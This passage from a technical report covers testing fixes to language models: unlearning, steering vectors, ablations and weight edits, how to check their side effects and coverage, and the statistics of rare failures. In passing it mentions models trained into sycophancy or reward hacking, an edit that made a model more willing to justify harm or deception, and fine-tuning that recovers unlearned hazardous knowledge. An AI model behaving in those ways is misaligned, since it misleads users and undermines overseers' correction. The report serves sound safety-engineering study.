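| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |

Gradient ascent trains on outputs, making the model worse at predicting the hazardous text. Here it also almost eliminated the model's ability to solve school math problems, as did negative preference optimization, another output-based method. RMU and SSPU largely avoided this loss, which is some evidence for choosing an internal target, though the output-based methods might have done better with other settings.

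SSPU's advantage over RMU in forgetting is less meaningful than it looks, because guessing gives 25% and a score of 23.9% doesn't show more complete forgetting than 25% would. The gain on GSM8K is more useful. The researchers report no separate measure of fluency, so their results don't show whether SSPU's answers about cybersecurity are readable.

The paper describes the irrelevant subspace as perpendicular to all the relevant directions, but its procedure makes directions perpendicular only within each subspace, so the two subspaces may not be fully separate. For example, if the relevant direction is (1, 0) and the irrelevant one is (0.6, 0.8), a vector in the irrelevant subspace has a component along the relevant direction that is 60% of its length. The relevant subspace may also be large. SSPU uses 1,024 features in a model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the weights could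 change in many directions without penalty.

### A boundary learned from examples

Anyone can read the condition in the Heartbleed patch that determines which messages the server drops. Rerouting has no such written condition. Researchers train the model to separate two collections of text, and it may learn a different distinction from the one they intended. If all the hazardous texts are technical papers and all the harmless ones are encyclopedia articles, the model could separate them by either style or danger.

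Harmless texts closer to the hazardous ones should give a more precise boundary. Li and colleagues collected some, but found that RMU worked better with Wikipedia, because texts close to the hazardous subject could teach the model what it was meant to forget. They thought using Wikipedia contributed to the loss of ordinary virology knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues used harmless biology papers, and CRISP kept more ordinary biology knowledge than RMU, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

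Zou and colleagues tested the boundary more directly by training separate models on six categories of harm. Each model resisted requests in the category it was trained on well. Its protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training examples, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. A developer therefore can't train on one kind of harm and assume the fix covers another.

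An engineer can compare the two weight files and list every number that changed, as with a software patch. But the list doesn't show which inputs will trigger the changed behavior. Khoriaty and colleagues make this objection to RMU, arguing that the weights it learns are as hard to interpret as any others. It is at least easy to detect when a circuit breaker takes effect. In the cases Zou and colleagues examined, the activation vectors turned sharply away from their old directions and often grew much longer. A monitor could detect this and show the user a clear refusal instead of broken text.

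### A removable change or a stored one

Ashuach and colleagues prefer a stored change for published models because recipients can't simply leave it out. The change also needs no extra computation for each token once the developer has merged any LoRA matrices into the weights. However, recipients can train the model further, which can bring removed knowledge back.

A disadvantage of retraining is that every request passes through the changed weights. A run-time change that applies only when a detector fires leaves all other requests unaffected. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested such a change on 100 harmless but provocative prompts. The detector never fired, so the models refused exactly as many prompts as before, 32% in one model and 3% in another. With only 100 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

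The stored change did better in a different test. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edits only weights in the part of the network that its authors link to refusal, and compares the result with Lee and colleagues' conditional steering across 30 combinations of model and type of harm. It counts a fix as usable if the model refuses no more than 10% of harmless requests. The weight edit met that limit in most combinations. With conditional steering, models often refused more of the harmful requests, but they exceeded the limit in several combinations. These results come from the weight edit's own developers, but they show that a removable fix isn't necessarily precise.

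A developer can keep LoRA matrices in a separate file and leave them out for some users, at least until merging them into the weights. Li and colleagues similarly propose restricting access to hazardous knowledge by giving the public the unlearned model and approved users, such as virology researchers, the original. With RMU, an operator would have to store and serve both versions of the model, whereas with a run-time fix they could serve both groups from one set of weights.

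## Checking for side effects

After patching a program, developers rerun the tests it used to pass to see whether the patch broke anything. A fix to a language model needs the same check, whether it adds a step at run time or changes the weights. But a model has far more behaviors than anyone has written tests for, so engineers have to choose which ones to check. It makes sense to begin with quick tests of broad abilities and finish with open-ended comparisons of what the model writes.

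### General benchmarks

Most of the studies described so far report a score such as MMLU before and after the fix. That will catch a fix that ruins the model, but individual answers can change without changing the average. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a fix turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right. The score stays at 70%, although the model now fails 40 questions it used to get right. Comparing the answers one by one would reveal this with almost no extra work. Some of these changes are harmless, because a model that was nearly guessing between two options may switch after any small disturbance. Newly wrong answers are more worrying if they have something in common, such as a subject.

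A benchmark can also miss side effects by testing only abilities that the fix was unlikely to harm. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of how steering one behavior affects others, finds that reasoning holds up well while social behavior and moral or political judgment shift most. Testing only reasoning would therefore make steering look safer than it is.

Engineers should also run the benchmark at the strength that users will get, because a fix that does little harm at low strength may do much more at high strength. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derive that, under their assumptions, the intended gain grows in proportion to the length of the steering vector, while the harm to helpfulness grows with the square of that length. If a vector of length 1 adds 10 points on the target behavior and removes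 1 point of general ability, a vector of length 4 adds 40 and removes 16.

### Cases close to the fault

The edit to mathematical signs would have broken far more correct signs than it repaired. A general benchmark would probably not have revealed this because few of its questions depend on these signs. Engineers therefore need to test a fix on cases that resemble the fault but that the model already handled correctly. For a fix that adds refusals, these could be harmless questions that sound dangerous.

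*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) used ROME to change ten facts in Llama-3 8B. Accuracy on the new versions of those facts rose from 0.358 to 0.983. On facts about similar subjects, which should have stayed the same, the edited model scored only 0.803. Five of the ten edits had a perfect score here, and the worst scored 0.5.

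The number of test cases matters too. Fifty cases without a failure, as in Qwen's integration test, are still consistent with a damage rate of up to about 6%, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. Even a large test set will miss damage to subjects that nobody thought were close to the intervention's target, which for CRISP might include flowers.

### Random changes of the same size

A side effect may come from the particular direction or component the engineer chose, or simply from the size of the change. Making a random change of the same size in the same place can help distinguish the two causes.

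In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) identified eight attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to help the model copy a value from earlier in the prompt. Erramilli matched each one with a control head from the same layer that had a similar output size but showed little of the copying behavior. Replacing the eight heads' outputs with averages lowered the correct value's lead by 3.454 logits, compared with 0.170 for the controls. The large effect therefore came from the heads' function rather than their layer or output size.

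If a change in a random direction does as much harm as one in the chosen direction, a better direction won't help, and the engineer has to make the change smaller. If only the chosen direction does harm, another direction might avoid it.

Random changes aren't necessarily harmless, though. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that random directions moved scores for various behaviors by only about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4. But *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025), which it cites, found that steering even in random directions can weaken safety behavior. An average can hide this, because if one reply in 500 drops from 4 to 1, the average falls by only 0.006. Engineers should therefore run the safety tests on the random controls as well.

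### Other safety behaviors

A fix for one safety problem can worsen another, as when steering a gender-bias feature increased age bias. In *SteeringSafety*, the shifts in social behavior and in moral or political judgment exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1 8B and reached about 5% on the other models. Suppressing refusals worsened sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering aimed at hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1 8B's to the right. The effects depended on the combination of steering method, model and target, so finding no side effects on one model is weak evidence that another will have none.

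Ong and colleagues measured side effects more systematically, across 67 behaviors in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each model toward about 50 of the behaviors, one at a time and at five strengths, on 96 prompts that ranged from coding to emotional support. A separate language model scored every reply for all 67 behaviors. For each pair of behaviors, the researchers fitted a line showing how the score for one changed as they steered harder toward the other.

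Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. One pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation. An engineer could check for this pattern quickly, but about half of the significant effects remained when the researchers removed it.

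The scores depend heavily on the judge, which is a language model. A second language model agreed with it closely, but human raters reproduced its ordering for only 4 of 15 prominent behaviors. The general finding that side effects are common is therefore more reliable than the finding of any particular side effect.

Findings conflict on whether a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts how much it harms safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models and found that steering could erode their safety behavior, especially when combined with simple attacks. The harm correlated with the overlap, and removing the overlapping part of the vector reduced the harm. But Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and the measured effect on refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes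 that removing the refusal direction does not fully restore safety, and removes a trained direction instead.

The disagreement may be partly because Ong and colleagues tested refusal on borderline requests rather than on attacks. Either way, low overlap isn't good evidence that a vector is safe, so an engineer still has to count refusals on harmful and harmless requests.

### Comparing free-form answers

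All these tests measure effects that someone had already thought of. Pope and colleagues built a pipeline to find other effects by comparing what a model writes before and after a change.

They sort prompts by subject and have both versions of the model answer them. For each subject, a language model reads 20 answers from each version and writes a short description of how the versions differ. Another language model then reads this description along with a held-out prompt and an answer that isn't labeled with the version that wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.

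If the description is accurate, the original model's answers should get higher ratings. Pope and colleagues measure this with AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed model. Suppose two answers from the original get 80 and 60, and two from the changed model get 70 and 20. The original's answer is rated higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random ratings would give about 0.5. The researchers keep a description only if it passes a significance test that corrects for the number of descriptions tried. A language model then summarizes the remaining descriptions as themes.

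To test this, the researchers secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring power. In every run, the pipeline produced at least one description that matched the persona, even from prompts written for other personas. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced a match. But the model rarely expressed some personas, and only 10% of groups revealed the one opposed to LGBTQ rights.

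The researchers then tested three real changes. In the first, reasoning distillation, Llama-3.1 8B learned from the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The others were the ten ROME edits and a published version of Llama-2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from a collection of 135 persona categories, from BOLD (openings of Wikipedia sentences) and from TruthfulQA. The table shows the number of validated differences, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

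| Change | Persona (135 tried) | BOLD (50 tried) | TruthfulQA (15 tried) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.740) | 25.3 (0.703) | 12.7 (0.707) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.626) | 37.3 (0.709) | 12.7 (0.705) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 (0.588) | 0.67 (0.578) |

These counts aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used 120 ratings per description for distillation, 200 for knowledge editing and 400 for unlearning. At the strictest threshold, a difference needs an AUC of about 0.68 to pass with 120 ratings but only about 0.60 with 400. The test for unlearning was therefore the most sensitive, which makes its count of zero on the persona prompts more convincing. The count for knowledge editing on those prompts was unstable, with a standard deviation of 12 between runs.

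Knowledge editing had the strangest side effects. One edit changed a model to say that a man named Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. The edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus or the USSR in answers to unrelated prompts, and described entertainers as political figures. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test on the persona statements showed almost no change, but that test compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, so it can't detect drift that begins later in the answer.

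The unlearned model more often left sentences unfinished, gave people the wrong roles or wrote something vague. These effects were mild, with no AUC above 0.644. The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected, but also rejected harmful ideas more consistently and was more likely to describe itself as an AI without personal goals. Many developers would welcome these last two changes, so a person still has to decide which of the differences the pipeline finds are damage.

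Its main weakness is that it can miss rare failures. Suppose a fix makes 2% of answers recognizably different and leaves the other 98% indistinguishable from the original's. The AUC is then 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51, far too close to chance to detect. About 20% of answers would have to change for the AUC to reach 0.60, so a fix that caused one dangerous answer in fifty would probably go unnoticed. The researchers also limited answers to 112 tokens and didn't test conversations. A description that lists several differences can also pass validation when some of them are wrong, as long as the whole description helps to tell the versions apart.

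Pope and colleagues name activation editing as a kind of intervention that needs auditing, but none of the three changes was activation steering. The method should also work for steering, because it needs only text from two versions of a model. An operator could run the same weights with and without a steering vector and repeat the comparison at each available strength. Comparing the steered model with one steered in a random direction would show which differences are specific to the vector. For conditional steering, the operator could use prompts that should not trigger the detector, and any validated difference would suggest false alarms. Testing all 200 descriptions would cost about $18 in fees, at about $0.09 each, plus the computation needed to generate the answers.

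### Predicting side effects

Fully testing every candidate fix requires many model replies. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 per model to measure side effects. If engineers could predict the worst side effects, they could discard some candidates early and test the others where damage is most likely.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature has one activation but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction has length 1 in the original model and 0.2 in the changed one, the change has probably suppressed that feature. A language model describes the affected features, and the researchers match the descriptions to MMLU subjects to predict which scores fell.

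Kassem and colleagues tested the method on three models after RMU had removed hazardous knowledge. According to the paper's chart, the method flagged 88% to 96% of the subjects whose scores had fallen, compared with 47% for random choices. (The text gives 98% for the model that the chart puts at 88%.) The researchers call this accuracy, but it measures only the share of damaged subjects that the method caught, so flagging every subject in MMLU would score 100%.

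The crosscoder also requires the changed model, so it can't reveal side effects before the change is made. Training it took about 200 million tokens of text, which is probably more work than running MMLU. It would be more useful for finding effects that no benchmark covers.

Ong and colleagues do make predictions beforehand, from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model. They fit a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the layer they plan to steer. They also train a probe r for each behavior at the later layer. The predicted effect on behavior B of steering toward behavior A is

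(W v_A)·r_B

where v_A is the steering vector for A. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), r_A = (1, −0.4) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Steering toward A should then raise B by 0.5, while steering toward B should lower A by 0.4. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is zero, so it would predict no effect either way.

Side effects between two behaviors can be asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors where steering either one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

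For the top tenth of predicted effects, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting which effects would be largest. An engineer could use it to decide what to test first, but not as a reason to skip a test.

Which measure predicts the side effects of steering sparse-autoencoder features seems to depend on the dictionary. In GPT-2-small, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that the best single predictor was how crowded the features' directions were. Screening features in advance reduced side effects on new text without significantly weakening the intended effect. In Llama-3.1 8B, a different measure worked for screening. An engineer with a new dictionary would therefore have to measure some side effects before knowing which predictor to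 trust.

An accurate prediction of an edit's average effect can still lead to a bad choice of edit. Erramilli shows this with edits to GPT-2-small that remove attention heads to lower the correct answer's lead by a target amount. Suppose the target is 1 logit. One edit lowers the lead by 1 on every prompt, while another alternates between 0 and 2. Both lower it by 1 on average, so someone who knew only the averages couldn't choose between them, even though the second misses the target by 1 on every prompt.

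In the experiment, a model that accounted for interactions between groups of heads reduced the error in predicting average effects from 0.486 to 0.395. But the edits it chose missed the target by almost as much as before (1.015 versus 1.016). Erramilli then trained a model to predict the size of the miss. In a later test with a target of 1, this reduced the average miss from 1.093 to 0.891. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same approach reduced the average miss over three targets from 0.955 to 0.870. In monitoring tasks, too, the monitor that best separated safe cases from unsafe ones didn't always prevent the most harm.

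Erramilli also included the option of making no edit. With a target of 1, leaving GPT-2-small unedited misses by 1, so the chosen edits were a modest improvement. With a target of 0.5, the edits missed by 46% more than making no edit. These results come from a single-author preprint and concern missed targets more than side effects, but the same reasoning applies to both. Engineers should predict how many cases a fix will harm, and by how much, because a fix can do large harm in some cases even when the average change is zero.

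### A checklist

Before using a fix, an engineer should have:

1. Benchmark results for the same questions before and after the fix, at the strength users will get, with a count for each subject of right answers that became wrong.
2. Results on at least 300 cases that resemble the fault and that the model already handled correctly, including the share the fix broke.
3. Results of the same tests, including those for safety, after several random changes of the same size in the same place.
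4. Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, and scores for bias and sycophancy, all measured on the model that will use the fix.
5. Differences in free-form answers that held up on new prompts, a person's judgment of which are harmful, and a separate search for rare failures.
6. For any side effect predicted but not yet tested, evidence that the prediction method has worked on this model or dictionary.
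7. The same measure of total harm for the unedited model, which the fix has to improve on.

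## Checking coverage, and what can be proved

A fix can pass every check for side effects and still leave much of the fault in place. Users report a fault as a handful of examples, and engineers usually look at similar examples to choose which part of the model to change, in what direction and how strongly. The fix may then depend on something those examples share, such as their wording or language. Sandoval's repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but never for 10.9 and 10.11. An edit can also block one use of knowledge but not another. For example, suppressing a French feature stopped the model from writing French but not from understanding it.

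### Building a test set

The first step is to restate the fault as a general rule. For example, "the model says 9.11 is larger than 9.8" might become "the model misorders decimals with different numbers of digits". Engineers can then vary things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as wording, format, language and stage of the conversation. Three versions of each of these four make 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen combinations cover every pair, such as Spanish with a table or a late turn with an indirect question. This design can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions are combined, so some random combinations are worth adding.

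Some categories of input should be held out until the fix is final. If engineers randomly split a set of English questions in a chat format, build a steering vector from one half and test it on the other, the test questions will share the language, format and other patterns of the questions used to build it. Holding out a whole language and a whole format makes the test harder and fairer.

Coverage is the share of the unmodified model's failures that the fix corrects, so the unmodified model must be tested too. If it fails 200 of 1,000 cases and the fix corrects 150 of them without breaking any others, coverage is 75%, but accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, which sounds better.

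### One vector, many inputs

Average results can hide poor coverage even on inputs that look alike. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behavior and opinions. They computed each vector as a difference of averages and applied it at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer showing the target behavior minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of this difference against strength measures how well steering works, and a negative slope means steering pushes the model the wrong way.

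On several of the 40 sets, steering pushed almost half of the questions the wrong way, partly because its effect depended on which letter, A or B, marked the target answer. Suppose steering raises the difference by 3 when the target answer is A and lowers it by 1 when the target answer is B. The average gain is 1, which looks like a modest success, although half of the questions get worse. The effect appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when computing the vectors. The letter that was easier to steer toward also varied between sets, so no single correction would remove the problem.

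They then added text to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked well without this text usually worked well with it, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama 2 7B and 0.694 for Qwen 1.5 14B. The effects were weaker on average, though, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer less well between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently. This last correlation was weak, but it is unwelcome for repair work, because engineers want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

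An engineer can get some warning of this from the data used to build the vector. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested steering on 36 of these question sets with Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. If one pair differs by (3, 0) and another by (−1, 0), the average is (1, 0), which points the wrong way for the second pair. Steering was also more reliable when examples with and without the behavior were well separated along the vector. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with clearly different directions but similar performance, so rewording the prompts is unlikely to help when a behavior steers badly.

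A probe can separate hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact) from correct answers without providing a direction that corrects them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters along the directions of hallucination probes. Steering never turned a hallucinated answer into a correct one at any of the six strengths tried on each model. The experiment changed only one position in one layer, so a better-tuned intervention might do more. But there is no obvious reason for a direction that marks an answer as false to contain the true one.

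### When later components make up for a removal

Another problem with removing a component is that the rest of the network may compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced an attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer's logit. When they did this to middle layers, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

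Some of it came from a later attention layer that began to contribute more. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to an answer's logit, and a later MLP layer subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

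Part of the effect has nothing to do with backups. A large steering vector shrinks everything else when the model rescales the residual stream, and removing a head usually does the opposite. If the model divides the stream by S before the removal and by S′ after it, and the head contributed c to the correct token's logit, then the removal changes that logit by about

(S/S′ − 1) · logit − (S/S′) · c

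With a logit of 15, c = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. A head that contributed 0.5 therefore appears to contribute only 0.21, although no other component has changed its behavior. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's contribution on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Because of self-repair, removing a component that promotes a wrong answer may weaken that answer less than attribution predicts, and by different amounts on different prompts. Self-repair may also partly explain why disabling fifteen layers hardly changed Phi's sign errors.

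### Finding the backups

Some backup components are hard to detect until the main component is removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* with a well-studied example from GPT-2-small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model write "Mary". Removing all three changes Mary's lead over John by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

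Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method measures the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the three main heads present and then without them, and ranks the heads by how much that effect grows. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not only on how badly the model is disturbed.

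If an ablation leaves some errors in place, an engineer could use the same procedure to find which components matter more than they did before the ablation. These backup components are candidates for a second edit, which needs its own tests for side effects because the backups may have other functions.

Whether anything really wakes up after an ablation is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair comes from counterweights that operate all the time. They describe a later component's response as

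E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose of the intervention and γ is a fixed number for that component. In the MLP example above, the layer always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the attention layer adds, so nothing has to detect the removal. On a task about judging facts, 68 of the 81 directions they examined in four models followed this law. If it holds widely, an engineer could measure the response at two doses and predict it at others. But 13 directions did not follow it, and Rushing and Nanda had concluded from their noisier data that self-repair probably has no single explanation. A backup that stays inactive until a signal falls below some threshold wouldn't follow a straight line either.

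### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Steering can lose its effect partway through an answer even though the vector is still being added. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five chat models toward sparse-autoencoder features unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while steering it toward body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to optics.

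Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of its answers, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers without steering. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they leave out answers that drift back to the subject without comment.

The model doesn't need to detect the steering itself to restart, and reading its own off-topic text is apparently enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% with steering. About 95% of the restarts without steering led to a better answer, compared with about half of those with steering.

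Staying on topic afterward is harder to explain. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The passage and the correction were the same length, so recent on-topic text accounts for only about half the improvement. Setting 26 associated features to zero reduced restarts by 25%, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not.

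All of this steering was meant to distract the model, and nobody yet knows how often the same thing happens with a steering vector that corrects a fault. In case it does, graders should read the whole answer, because the fault could come back after a good opening, and they should test with the operator's real system prompt. Telling Llama to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, and many operators give similar instructions.

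### Training removed knowledge back in

A developer who publishes a model's weights needs to know whether a fix survives further training. Muhamed and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the hazardous questions themselves, and accuracy rose. This attack is realistic, but the result can't show whether the knowledge had remained in the model, because the model could have learned the answers during fine-tuning.

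Retraining a model on half of the removed facts and testing it on the other half separates recovery of old knowledge from new learning. Suppose a developer teaches a model 200 invented, unrelated facts, applies the removal method, then retrains the model on 100 of them and tests it on the other 100. Since the facts are unrelated, a model that had lost them should still be guessing on the other 100, scoring about 25% on four-option questions. If it scores 70%, most of the knowledge was still there and the method had only blocked access to it. A second copy that never learned any of the facts should go through the same retraining and test, to confirm that the first 100 facts give no clues to the others.

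Retraining with a low learning rate or for only a few dozen steps may recover nothing where a stronger attempt would succeed, so the developer should try several settings and report the highest score. It also makes sense to test retraining on harmless text, because a customer who adapts the model for an ordinary purpose could undo the fix by accident.

### What zero failures allows

Suppose a fix passes every test in a set of n. If its true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

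(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The 3/n formula gives the earlier limits of 6% for 50 passes and 1% for 300, and reaching 0.1% takes 3,000. If an assistant receives a million requests a day that could trigger the fault, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean a thousand failures a day. A single failure in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n. An engineer who corrects that failure and reruns the same tests can't go back to 3/n, because those tests have shaped the fix.

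The tests have to be independent. Sandoval's thousand identical runs count as one test, and ten paraphrases of each of 30 questions count as somewhere between 30 and 300 tests.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of inputs that the tests sampled. If 270 tests are in English and 30 in Swahili, and all of them pass, the limit is 1% overall but about 10% for Swahili. Spreading 300 tests over the 81 combinations described earlier gives fewer than four for each, which is too few to rule out a 50% failure rate in any one of them. Random tests will also almost never find a failure that occurs on one prompt in a million, but someone trying to break the fix may search until they find it.

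### Proving a bound

A proof can cover every input without sampling if there is a specification and a way to check it with a practical amount of compute. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a model works reduces the compute needed for the check. They trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights.

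There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This exhaustive check counts as a proof and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. It takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and the number of inputs grows 64-fold with each number added to the list.

The models find the largest number in a simple way. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to into the output. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, then 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40, so the model outputs 41. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

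This knowledge lets the proof skip most inputs. For example, a list might have 40 as its largest number, 12 as its last, and 7 and 30 as the other two. Because each number's contribution is added to the rest, this list falls halfway between one with two 7s and one with two 30s. If the model gets both of those right, it must also get the mixed list right, as long as the proof allows for the worst possible order. The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, of which there are at most about 262,000.

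| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also use the structure of the attention | 70.2% | 2 million |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Suppose 100 small leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1 roughly at random. Their sum is typically around 1, but the worst case is 10, which may be enough to change the model's answer. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of unexplained errors as a main obstacle. Some of their shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% that guessing would give.

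More faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees, so the method can also test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A good explanation makes the bound tight and the program fast. The paper also cites later work from 2024 and 2025 that uses the method. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A compact proof has an advantage here because a poor explanation weakens its guarantee but never makes it false.

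That is still a long way from certifying a repaired chat model. An 8-billion-parameter model has about a million times as many weights, and most of the faults in earlier sections have no specification as clear as "the largest number". A guarantee of 95% accuracy also doesn't identify the inputs that make up the other 5%. Proofs will probably be useful first for narrow tasks with exact answers, such as decimal comparison, and even there a proof would have to account for every part of the network that affects the answer.

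### Models with named concepts

Engineers can also build the model so that they don't have to search for the parts afterward. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts a list of concepts that experts have named, then bases its answer on that list. Lee and colleagues cite a model for grading knee arthritis from X-rays that did significantly better after experts corrected its intermediate predictions. If the answer can depend only on the named concepts, a correction to one of them applies to every case that uses it, whatever the wording. But experts have to choose the concepts, and their lists often don't carry over to another task or even another dataset.

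The company Guide Labs has tried this on a much larger scale with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. According to *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated March 2026), an article by the company's chief executive, the model breaks every prediction down into contributions from about 33,000 concepts it was trained to represent, about 100,000 more it discovered during training, and a residual. A separate system labeled the training text with concepts, so experts did not have to. The company claims that the model performs about as well as others trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data.

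It also claims that suppressing the responsible concepts reduces harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labeled examples achieves. The article doesn't describe the prompts behind these figures or report what else the suppression changed. If accurate, the figures imply coverage of about 64%, which is low for a model designed to make such fixes easy. The remaining harmful outputs may come from concepts that nobody suppressed, or from the residual, which is unnamed and corresponds to the error ε that a sparse autoencoder leaves. Adebayo could distinguish these explanations by also removing the residual and measuring how many harmful outputs remain.

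## Choosing between an internal fix and behavioral training

Guide Labs claims that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs more than fine-tuning did. Many studies of internal fixes include no such comparison, and Orgad and colleagues cite this as one reason interpretability has had little practical effect.

### The case for an internal fix

Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, presents them as a way to fix what goes wrong in training. The notes for its Latent Space podcast interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, compare current training to "slurping supervision through a straw". In the interview, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, pointed to models that flattered users too much after training or had learned to earn rewards in unintended ways. She added that companies that train a model for their own purposes can find that it has learned noise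 instead of the task.

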